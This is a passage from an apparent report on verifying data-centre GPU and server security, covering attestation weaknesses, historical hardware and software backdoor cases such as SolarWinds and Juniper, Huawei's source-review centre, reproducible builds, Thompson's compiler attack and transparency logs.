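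AMD says a customer can confirm the fix from the attestation report. The customer can then refuse to send data to a machine that lacks the fix. This works only if the report gives the true version, which is no longer certain on one generation of AMD's chips.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a machine with old, flawed firmware could not pass itself off as an updated one. In simplified form, the chip holds a secret seed and computes the key for firmware version *v* (a number from 0 to 255) by hashing the seed repeatedly:

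key for version *v* = H applied (255 − *v*) times to the seed

Old firmware cannot compute a newer version's key, because that would require reversing the hash. But anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with this design. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version on Milan. An operator who did the same could falsely tell a customer that a Milan server had the microcode fix.

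Shen and Qin did not test GPUs, and Nvidia's design differs in its details. But Nvidia's attestation key also comes from a secret fused into the chip, so a GPU would have the same problem if someone extracted that secret.

Flaws of this type continue to appear. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one in some Zen 5 products that could let a host administrator interfere with a protected virtual machine.

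### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD has no plans for mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that no microcode update can change how its processors encrypt memory, so it could do little for existing chips even if it changed its position.

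This reply is honest, since no product resists every attack and a published threat model tells customers what they are buying. A vendor can still choose to fix an attack outside its threat model. AMD did so for another physical attack, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025.

Whether the reply is good enough depends on why the customer distrusts the operator. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, confidential computing aims to remove the need to trust the provider's software, namely its boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). Leaving out physical attacks matters little if the customer is worried about a hacker who has taken over the operator's systems or an administrator snooping remotely.

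The reply leaves out the most obvious danger to a customer who is worried about the operator, which is that the operator owns the building, employs the guards and can open any server at any time. A government could also order it to do so. Secret Labs, whose blockchain network was among those affected, argues that attaching the equipment is effectively impossible in a data centre because certified cloud providers tightly control and monitor access. This is a reasonable argument about outsiders, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts the people controlling access.

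A threat model can reasonably exclude attacks that need a specialist laboratory. Gu and colleagues exclude opening a GPU's package to probe its memory, which is difficult and could easily destroy the chip. But the main processor's memory is in removable modules, and the $1,000 needed to attack it is trivial beside the cost of a GPU server, so an operator that wanted to cheat would target the modules instead.

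Chuang and colleagues object mainly to how people use TEEs. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, so the operator may be a stranger with a server at home. A hospital that rents from a large cloud company is much safer, because the company has a reputation to lose and probably has little interest in one hospital's records. But the hospital is then relying on the company's good behaviour, which confidential computing was supposed to make less necessary.

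### Vouching for the owner or the premises

A full fix requires a different kind of memory encryption, and therefore new processors. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that organisations vouch for their machines instead.

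Under this scheme, an organisation reads the unique ID of each main processor from evidence that the chip's vendor has signed. It then issues its own certificate for that ID. A customer carries out the usual attestation and makes one more comparison:

chip ID in the attestation evidence = chip ID in the organisation's certificate

If someone extracts a key from a server at home and forges a report with it, the customer rejects the report because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that server's ID, which the organisation has not certified. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate when it sells the machine, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

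TEE Anchor should work well against strangers who use their own hardware. A hospital could also use it to confirm that its records were going to the cloud company it had chosen and not to an unknown subcontractor. Once the hospital can trust the main processor's report again, the virtual machine can check the GPU as Nvidia intended.

Sakurai offers almost no protection against a dishonest operator. It assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and leaves the organisation to deal with bad management and supply-chain tampering. An operator could certify its own servers and then open them up. The certificate also records who claims a machine but not where it is.

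Intel and AMD offer similar endorsements. Sakurai complains that each works only on its maker's chips and that AMD's version is meant for cloud providers.

Other proposals tie the attestation result to a known location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) links a virtual machine's report to a separate security component in the host, and the cloud provider certifies that this component is its own. Sakurai objects that this adds a few hundred milliseconds of delay and any flaws in the extra component. Like TEE Anchor, it also has the weakness of relying on the provider's word.

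Secret Labs and several other blockchain projects took a different approach after TEE.fail. Members of their group, also called Proof of Cloud, check one another's servers to confirm that the machines are in proper data centres. According to Sakurai, the group keeps a signed, append-only register of chip IDs and locations. Adding a machine takes a majority vote and costly evidence, such as a member seeing the machine in person or a tamper-evident radio tag.

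Inspection is slow and expensive, but it is the proposal that most helps a customer who distrusts the operator, because someone other than the operator has looked at the machine. But a visit shows only where the server was that day. To rule out TEE.fail, the inspectors would also need to know that nobody opened the server afterwards, and the operator would still control the building. Locating the server by signal timing would not rule out the attack either, because it can't detect equipment attached to a server that has never moved.

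### Which adversaries these studies concern

These results help the operator most. TEE.fail requires time alone with a server, which both the operator and a dishonest technician can get. Whoever controls the host, whether the operator or an outsider who has broken in, could exploit the H100 leaks and the AMD flaws.

The same flaws matter for export enforcement, where the US government would rely on the evidence and the operator might be a smuggler, who could keep the machines out of inspectors' sight for years. TEE.fail could defeat a location check that relied on the main processor's report. It would not by itself defeat a check in which each GPU signed the reply with its own key, because the researchers did not extract a GPU's key.

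Nvidia needs none of these attacks, and fixing every flaw described here would not change its power over a GPU. TEE.fail poses little threat to a Chinese company that owns and runs its own H20s, and the company would learn almost nothing about Nvidia from it.

AMD's weak hash function shows how a supplier could build an effective back door and later call it a mistake. Anyone who knew about the weakness could have written microcode that five generations of processors would accept. There is no sign that AMD introduced the weakness on purpose, but it would have looked the same if AMD had, and it took a team at Google to find it.

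Breaking a chip's defences is also one of the few ways outsiders can see how its closed parts work. AMD had published nothing about how it protected the secret seed, so Shen and Qin could study that protection only after using another flaw to run their own code on the processor that guards the seed.

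## Recorded cases of abused or hidden remote access

Nobody has publicly shown that a supplier hid a remote shut-off in a data-centre GPU. But people have found hidden or hijacked access in other equipment, including firewalls, cipher machines, trains and the BMCs in GPU servers. These cases give some idea of who abuses remote access, how they get it and how others find out.

These cases also provide a rough test of remote attestation, though a hypothetical one, because most of the products had nothing like it. The test is whether the check would have failed if a root of trust had measured the affected component and a verifier had compared the result with the supplier's reference values.

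### An accidental opening in the BMC

The firmware in a BMC often comes from a company other than the server's maker. AMI is one of the largest such companies, and its MegaRAC firmware had a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let attackers in without a password. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, discovered the flaw and disclosed it on 11 March 2025. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker could forge part of a web request so that it seemed to come from the server's own host, and the BMC would then grant full administrative access. AMI rated the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

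An attacker who got in could do most of what the CAC feared from a kill switch. Eclypsium told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker could install ransomware, tamper with firmware and permanently disable parts of the motherboard. Eclypsium's own account adds that an attacker could force endless restarts, which the operator can stop only by going to the machine. The GPUs in a server disabled this way are unusable, even if their own firmware is secure.

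*Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* lists the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Supermicro, as well as China's Huawei, among those known to use the affected product line. A Chinese buyer who switched to Huawei to escape American control could have bought servers with the same flaw, in firmware from the same American company.

On 25 June 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. The attackers' identity is not public. Eclypsium thought Chinese espionage groups were the most likely culprits, but without details of the attacks this is an informed guess.

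It is also unclear how long the flaw had existed. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* notes that it resembles one Eclypsium reported in 2023. CISA confirmed the attacks 15 weeks after disclosure, but they may have begun earlier.

Attestation would not have detected the break-in, because the attacker logs in to genuine BMC firmware and every hash still matches. If the attacker then replaced that firmware, an attestation check that covered the BMC would probably fail. The GPU's own report doesn't cover the BMC, so it would show neither the break-in nor the replacement.

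Even a check that covers the BMC can have flaws. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a flaw that the security company Binarly found in the root of trust on some Supermicro boards. A crafted firmware image could carry an altered table that misdirected the signature check, so the board would accept the image. If the same table also determined what the root of trust measured, the altered firmware might pass attestation too. A separate chip that hashed all of the flash memory should detect the altered firmware.

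Attestation would have worked better against iLOBleed, malware that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in the BMCs of HPE servers in 2021. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) dates its arrival to about 2020 and says that it could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the BMC's firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and remained installed. The administrator had no easy way to notice, because the compromised controller itself reported the new version number. A root of trust below that firmware would have measured the altered code and exposed it.

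An operator's customers can also be attackers. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented a whole server from a cloud company could leave malicious BMC firmware on it for the next customer.

### BMC and management flaws in 2026

In August 2026 HD Moore, a security researcher and co-founder of runZero, announced a set of new BMC flaws. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that there were 123, in products from eight vendors, and that most had no fix at the time. runZero lists Supermicro, Dell and HPE among the affected makers, all of which sell GPU servers, as well as AMI's MegaRAC and the open-source OpenBMC. In September *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's site, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

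Moore called BMCs "a sanctioned backdoor" to the hardware behind them. Under the working test for back doors, a BMC counts as management rather than a back door, because the operator knows about it and can restrict access. But Moore's phrase is a fair description for operators who don't know that their BMC is reachable. Some of the devices he found controlled about a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had a web login with no password.

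Such exposure is usually accidental. On many servers, the host and the BMC share a single network port. If the BMC's settings reset, it can pick up an address on whatever network that port is connected to, and the separate management network that Nvidia recommends no longer protects it.

In July 2026, the security firm Lava counted 36,872 exposed server management interfaces, including BMCs in AI data centres (Mitchell 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). Nearly 25,000 of them gave out data derived from a password before anyone had logged in. Moore's separate scan found 23,000 to 25,000 devices with the same problem, so Lava's count of these is probably about right.

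Dan Farmer, another researcher, described this leak in 2013, and the US government issued an alert that July. Nobody hid the leak, but it persists 13 years later because the standard that many BMCs use for remote commands requires it.

On 22 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in Nvidia Infrastructure Controller, its program for automating the management of whole servers. The worst, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, was a credential written into the code, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). Nvidia removed it in version 2.0.

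Many people think of a "back door" as a fixed credential that the owner doesn't know about. Programmers also leave such credentials behind by accident after testing, and there is no sign that Nvidia meant to keep access. Attestation would have succeeded, because the credential was part of the official release.

A less serious flaw affected DCGM Exporter, a program that passes on readings from Nvidia GPUs. Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that attackers could use the flaw to crash GPU monitoring without logging in, and that hundreds of GPU servers were exposed. The operator would lose the readings, but the GPUs should have kept working.

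### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a malicious update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor and manage their networks. Attackers had broken into the company by September 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

The attackers installed a program on the system that built Orion. Whenever a build began, this program replaced one source file with a version that contained a back door. It restored the original after the build, so a developer who opened the file the next day would have seen nothing wrong. The attackers did not need to steal the signing key, because SolarWinds compiled and signed the altered software as usual.

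SolarWinds began distributing the tampered updates in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The back door waited for up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, who then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, fewer than 1% of the customers who had installed it. The attackers never used the back door on the other customers' networks, so a search there for signs of data theft would have found nothing.

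FireEye, a security company that used Orion, uncovered the operation in December 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and they traced the intrusion back to the update. By then the tampered releases had been available for almost nine months. The attackers might have gone undetected for much longer if they had not broken into FireEye, since few of their other victims specialise in investigating intrusions.

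Attestation would have passed every tampered copy, because the reference values would have come from the same build as the back door. An intruder in Nvidia's build system could plant a back door in GPU firmware that attestation would also pass.

### Crypto AG: a supplier with secret owners

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The BND left in 1993 and the CIA stayed until 2018. Under their ownership, Crypto AG sold many customers machines with weakened algorithms, so the agencies could read messages that looked properly encrypted. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed this in February 2020, using the CIA's internal history.

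Customers had been suspicious for decades. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He told his interrogators that he knew of no manipulation, which was true, because the owners had told only a handful of people at the company that the machines were rigged.

Crypto AG also made different versions for different customers. Friendly governments could get strong machines while others got weak ones, so testing one country's machine could not show that another's was secure. The H20 poses a similar problem because Nvidia designed it only for the Chinese market. Finding no back door in an H100 in Texas would be only partial evidence that an H20 in Shanghai had none, even though both are Hopper chips.

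The Crypto AG case shows that governments used a supplier to deceive its customers for half a century, but it doesn't show that they could do the same with a GPU shut-off command. The agencies never needed to send a command to a Crypto AG machine, because they could intercept the messages in transit. A shut-off command has to reach the chip somehow or be built in as a preset date.

Attestation would have been no help at all. The machines worked exactly as their maker had designed them.

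### Juniper: one party's weakness, altered by another

In December 2015 the American company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its firewalls. One change let anyone with a particular password log in as an administrator. Another let anyone who intercepted a customer's encrypted traffic decrypt it.

The second change exploited an existing weakness. ScreenOS used a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency had designed. It depends on a published constant, *Q*. Whoever chooses *Q* can choose it together with a secret number that lets anyone who knows it predict the generator's later output and work out the encryption keys. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2007. Juniper adopted Dual EC the next year with its own *Q* and said that a second generator made the output safe, but a programming error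 caused ScreenOS to skip the second generator.

In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with another. Anyone who knew the secret number for the new *Q* could then decrypt traffic, while the firewalls kept working normally. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had asked for Dual EC and that hackers linked to China had altered it. Juniper has not publicly confirmed either claim, and nobody has shown that anyone held the secret number for the original *Q*.

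Nvidia used Clipper to argue that a deliberate opening is dangerous because somebody else may take it over. Juniper is a much better example of that danger. Most of the mechanism was already in place, so whoever changed *Q* did not have to design a back door or secretly add much code.

Juniper says it found the changes during an internal code review, about three years after someone altered *Q*. Once Juniper announced them, customers knew where to look, and Moore, the BMC researcher, published the administrator password three days later. The password looked like an ordinary line of debugging text, so it was easy to miss.

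The altered code went out in Juniper's official releases, so attestation would have returned a pass, as with SolarWinds.

### Newag: trains that would not start

The case of Newag, a Polish train maker, is the closest to the suspected kill switch because researchers accuse the company of disabling trains it had already sold. In 2022 a regional railway in Lower Silesia sent some of its Newag Impuls trains to an independent workshop, SPS, instead of to Newag. Several would not start. Railway Technology reports that four trains failed before they went to SPS, while RAILTARGET reports that they stopped in the workshop. A train that SPS meant to use for towing stopped when workers coupled it to one of the others, and another Impuls failed in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin.

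Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced contractual penalties for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

Dragon Sector examined the software in the trains' on-board computers and reported that it contained deliberate locks. Their triggers seemed chosen to stop a train after it had visited an independent workshop. The researchers said that the software in some trains compared the GPS position with the coordinates of rival workshops. They also worked out how to unlock the trains. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy.

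Newag strongly denies installing the locks. In Warsaw in 2024, it sued SPS and the researchers for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). It is seeking almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) in the copyright case, which opened on 28 August 2024. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, reports that the company has accepted that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. This admission removes one explanation that would clear Newag, that Dragon Sector created the locks, but it does not prove who wrote them.

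If Dragon Sector is right, attestation would have returned a pass, because the software came from the manufacturer. The result would still have been useful in court, since a match with Newag's signed reference values would have tied the locks to Newag, and a mismatch would have been evidence that somebody else had added them. Owners who keep a supplier's manifests may therefore find them more useful as evidence after an incident than for preventing one.

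The 6-million-złoty lawsuit may also discourage independent researchers from taking apart suppliers' firmware, so outsiders may find less in future.

### The report of chips on Supermicro boards

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture. It said that the boards had reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips could alter instructions on their way to the BMC and give outsiders access to the server.

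Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

The story remains unproven. Such an implant is possible, and the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated the basic idea on a Supermicro board within months. But a single board with an unexplained chip would have largely settled the matter, and eight years later nobody has produced one in public. That counts against the report, given how many companies supposedly had these boards.

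If the chips did exist, the result of attestation would depend on where they were placed. Attestation would fail if a chip changed the BMC's firmware before the root of trust measured it, but not if the chip changed instructions after the measurement. In both cases the GPU's own report would look normal.

### What thieves took from Nvidia in 2022

Nvidia discovered intruders in its network on 23 February 2022. It later confirmed that they had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information. The group responsible, Lapsus$, claimed to have a terabyte of data and published part of it, including source code for DLSS, software that improves the graphics in games.

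The published files also included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Other criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because of a rule meant to keep old drivers working.

These certificates were for signing Windows software and could not be used to sign firmware for a data-centre GPU. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the keys that sign such firmware, or the keys on which Nvidia's attestation depends. The group said it also had firmware and circuit files, but nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed this. Such files would help an attacker look for flaws, but would not let the attacker sign anything.

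GPU attestation does not measure the software on the host, so it would not have caught the malware. With a stolen firmware-signing key, Lapsus$ could have got past secure boot, but it would also have had to forge Nvidia's manifests to get past attestation.

One of Lapsus$'s demands was that Nvidia remove a limit it had built into some gaming GPUs from 2021. The limit detected when the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia had announced the limit publicly and said that the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another so that owners could not remove it. Nvidia then accidentally lifted the limit on one model by releasing the wrong driver.

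The mining limit shows that Nvidia can make a GPU detect a kind of work and slow down, using the same signed firmware and drivers that customers install for other reasons. The limit needed no message from outside, so it was not a remote switch. Buyers could choose another card, but they could not remove the limit from one they owned.

### The cases compared

The table lists the cases with known or alleged misuse. The last column assumes a check that covers the affected component, unless otherwise noted.

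| Case | Who acted | Layer | How it came out | Time until then | Would attestation have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC | Unknown outsiders | BMC | Eclypsium's research; CISA confirmed attacks | Unknown | Not the break-in; probably any change of firmware |
| iLOBleed | Unknown outsiders | BMC firmware | Amnpardaz's analysis | About a year | Yes |
| SolarWinds | Russia's SVR, from inside the build system | Signed update | FireEye investigated its own break-in | Almost nine months from release | No |
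| Crypto AG | The secret owners | Product design | Leaked CIA history | 50 years | No |
| Juniper | Unknown; reportedly hackers linked to China | Official releases | Juniper's code review | About three years | No |
| Newag (disputed) | The manufacturer, according to researchers | On-board software | Trains stopped | Unknown | No, but it could have shown whose software it was |
| Supermicro chips (unproven) | Chinese agents, according to Bloomberg | Circuit board | Press report | Not applicable | Depends on the chip's position |
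| Nvidia's stolen certificates | Lapsus$, then other criminals | Windows software | Nvidia found the breach; Lapsus$ published the keys | Not public | No; a GPU's report omits host software |

The answers in the last column depend mostly on when somebody changed the code, and less on who did it. Attestation works against changes made after the supplier has fixed its reference values, as with iLOBleed, but fails against earlier ones. The SVR was an outsider to SolarWinds, but it got into the build early enough to have the supplier's powers. Even an operator who trusts Nvidia completely therefore has to consider an attack that uses the supplier's powers, because someone else might carry it out through Nvidia.

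In the supplier-level cases, Juniper's staff found problems by reading their own code, and British reviewers did the same with Huawei's. FireEye noticed an odd phone registration, and reporters obtained a secret history of Crypto AG. None of these cases was discovered by checking a signature or a hash.

The locks on the Polish trains stopped them during ordinary maintenance, which gave the owner a reason to pay someone to investigate. This is probably the most relevant detail for a GPU kill switch, because a switch that a government was saving for a crisis would cause no such trouble beforehand. It would be more like the back door in the thousands of Orion installations that the SVR did not exploit, whose owners saw no sign that anything was wrong.

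These cases were all discovered, so they can't show how common back doors are, and they were probably easier to find than average. If the CIA's history had stayed secret, Crypto AG might still be a rumour. Nobody knows how many products investigators have searched without finding a back door, because clean results rarely make the news.

The lack of a known case in a data-centre GPU is only mildly reassuring. The H100 and related GPUs have been on sale for about four years, and Juniper took three years to find a change in its own software, even with full access to the source code. Nvidia's customers don't have that access to Nvidia's code.

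## Source-code review, reproducible firmware and public logs

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where reviewers read the Chinese company's source code on behalf of the British government. Huawei set it up by agreement with the government, which was worried about the Huawei equipment in the country's phone and broadband networks. The centre became the longest public trial of reviewing a distrusted supplier's source code. A Chinese centre for checking Nvidia's firmware would face much the same problems.

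### Inside the Huawei centre

HCSEC's staff worked for a Huawei subsidiary but needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), which supervised the centre, 38 people worked there at the end of 2018, in a building that Huawei had approved to hold all its source code. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

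In 2018 the reviewers evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the phone companies. Many were basic, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in publicly accessible programs. Some remained from versions that HCSEC had already criticised. The NCSC blamed bad engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible for the defects.

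That verdict is less reassuring than it sounds, because source review is good at finding weaknesses but poor at establishing intent. A deliberate flaw would have been hard to pick out among several hundred accidental ones, and a default password lets an intruder in whether a spy or a careless programmer left it there.

HCSEC also could not show that the source code it reviewed matched the binaries running on the networks. Binaries are the machine code that a compiler produces from source code. To check for a match, HCSEC tried to rebuild Huawei's products in Banbury and compare the results with the official versions, a test the board called binary equivalence. Huawei supplied four products for a pilot. By the 2019 report, only one, a piece of broadband equipment, had a repeatable build, and no British phone company could use that version because it depended on other versions that they did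 not have.

The problem was how Huawei built its software. Its build virtual machines contained remnants of earlier builds, some compilers gave different output from the same input, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The board wrote that until Huawei fixed this, nobody could be confident that the binaries in British networks were built from the source code examined in Banbury.

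In its *Annual Report 2020*, the board said that HCSEC had verified eight builds, but that each was still "a bespoke project" and not a routine product of Huawei's process. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The *Annual Report 2021* recorded further progress on this but no overall improvement in software quality.

Having to analyse every version in use made the review harder for HCSEC. In 2019 four British phone companies were using five versions of Huawei's software for 5G base stations. Huawei said that all five came from a global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

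The board's confidence fell as its reviewers learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board could offer "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, and it repeated that wording in 2019 and 2020. Even this limited assurance depended on HCSEC's knowledge of the defects, which by then was good enough for the NCSC to tell Huawei what to fix in an emergency.

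American sanctions then led Huawei to begin replacing American components in its equipment, and HCSEC expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence. In July 2020 the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain products because it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about them. A decade of review had given Britain a good understanding only of the versions already in use.

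Huawei (2019) said in reply to its critics that no other technology provider had opened its source code to such strict review. The point is fair, though Huawei had an obvious interest in making it. A similar centre in China would give the CAC far better evidence about the H20 than a blog post does.

Nvidia would have a good reason to refuse, however. HCSEC reported each flaw to the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance, as it did in 2019. A Chinese centre with the same rules would tell the Chinese government about weaknesses in GPUs that companies use worldwide, possibly before Nvidia heard of them.

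### Rebuilding the binary

Reproducible builds are the general answer to HCSEC's difficulty with binaries. According to *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such builds, the same source code built in a defined software environment should produce a bit-for-bit identical binary on any machine at any time. In 2015, members of Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a version of Linux, launched the main effort to spread the practice.

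Ordinary builds of the same source code often produce different binaries. The compiler may write the date or the name of the source folder into the binary, or process files in the order the disk lists them. Developers can remove these differences one at a time. Anyone with the source can then build the program and compare its hash with that of the released binary.

For a GPU, a reproducible build would supply the link that attestation lacks. In simplified form, an owner wants to know that

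H(build(source)) = reference value = measurement from the GPU.

Attestation checks that the firmware loaded on a GPU matches the released firmware. With the source code and a reproducible build, an outsider could also check that the released firmware was built from that source. Together, the two checks would connect code that somebody has read to the code that a particular GPU has loaded.

Reproducible builds would have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds, because a customer who compiled the original source on a clean machine would have got a different binary from the one SolarWinds had signed.

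Firmware has two complications that most programs lack. The official file carries a signature that only the supplier can produce, so the comparison must exclude it. If the supplier also encrypts the file, as Nvidia does on the DGX B200, outsiders cannot compare anything until the supplier also provides a decrypted copy.

Developers of confidential-computing software seldom make it reproducible, even though attestation is central to it. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 applications for the protected modes of Intel's and AMD's processors. Of these, 88 lacked the source code, a reference to compare a build with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched ten, three of them only after the developers had supplied unpublished details. More than a quarter of the 115 were academic projects, none of which was reproducible.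 Only 12% of the others were.

Small details could prevent a match. Microsoft's CCF framework matched only after its developers told the researchers the name of the folder where their own system had built it. One version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, could not match because its measured binary included a signature made with an undisclosed key. A later version for AMD's processors did match. Ten of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed said reproducibility was not a priority or that they had not considered it.

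Reproducibility also depends on good records. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes reproducible builds from verifiable ones, which let an outsider with only the published binary find out which source and environment produced it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users gain nothing until independent parties rebuild the software, compare the builds and publish the results, and that very few do.

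A laboratory that Nvidia and a customer both accepted could read the firmware's source code under a confidentiality agreement, rebuild the firmware and publish the hash, so the source need not be public. The customer would have to trust the laboratory, but that is easier than trusting the supplier, especially if there are several laboratories in different countries.

### Thompson's compiler attack

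All this assumes that the compiler is honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that a compiler can insert a back door that no source code shows. The attack works on a compiler that people use to compile its own later versions:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password.
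2. The attacker adds another rule. When the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deletes both rules from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean. But compiling the clean compiler with the installed one produces another corrupted compiler, which adds the secret password again whenever it compiles the password program. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) shows the attack working.

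A reproducible build does not help here, because everyone who uses the corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted binary. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself. He also warned that the same trick works at lower levels, and *Reflections on trusting trust* (2016) quotes his warning that a well-made microcode bug "will be almost impossible to detect".

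Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a practical reply. The tester needs a second, unrelated compiler, *T*, which the attacker has probably not corrupted in the same way. Let *S* be the source of the suspect compiler and *C* its binary, and suppose that *C* normally compiles itself. The tester compiles the source twice:

stage 1 = *S* compiled with *T*

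stage 2 = *S* compiled with stage 1

and then checks whether stage 2 and *C* are identical.

Stage 1 will differ from *C*, because different compilers turn the same source into different machine code. But stage 1 and an untampered *C* both do what *S* specifies, so they should give the same output for the same input. When *C* compiles *S* it produces another copy of *C*, and when stage 1 compiles *S* it produces stage 2, so stage 2 should match *C* exactly. If *C* contains Thompson's hidden rules, stage 2 will lack them and the two will not match.

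Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers. He used an Intel compiler to check GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and the result matched bit for bit. Another of the four had been deliberately corrupted, and the method detected it.

*T* can have flaws, as long as it does not contain the same attack. To avoid detection, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might choose. The tester needs the suspect compiler's source and a second compiler that can compile it, and the suspect compiler must give the same output each time. A match shows only that the compiler does what its source specifies, so a compiler with malicious source will also match.

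Thompson's attack is a fairly minor worry for someone who suspects Nvidia, because a supplier that keeps its firmware source closed can put a shut-down command directly in the source without corrupting a compiler. The attack matters more if Nvidia is the victim, or once it has opened its source to reviewers.

### How a public log exposes a special version

Source review and reproducible builds show what is in one release. They do not stop a supplier from giving reviewers one version and a particular customer another, which is roughly what Crypto AG did with its cipher machines. The best defence against this is a transparency log, a public record of releases that the supplier can add to but cannot delete from without someone noticing.

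Such logs usually arrange the entries in a tree of hashes. With four releases whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the log publishes a single root:

root = H( H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

Changing any entry changes the root. Proving that release 3 is in the log requires only *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂), which anyone can combine with the hash of release 3 to recompute the root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, and a log with 1,000 releases needs about ten hashes.

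The protection comes from how people use the log:

1. The supplier adds the measurement of every release to the log and publishes the new root.
2. The customer's software asks for proof that a release is in the log before it installs the release or sends data to a machine running it. It refuses anything without a proof.
3. Outsiders keep copies of earlier roots, check that each new root only adds entries, and compare the roots that different customers receive.
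4. Researchers obtain the logged releases and examine them.

Suppose a government secretly orders a supplier to send one cloud company a firmware update with a shut-down command. If the supplier leaves the update out of the log, the cloud company's software rejects it. If the supplier logs the update, everyone can see an extra release. The supplier could show the cloud company a separate log, but its root would differ from the public log's, and the comparison in step 3 would reveal the difference.

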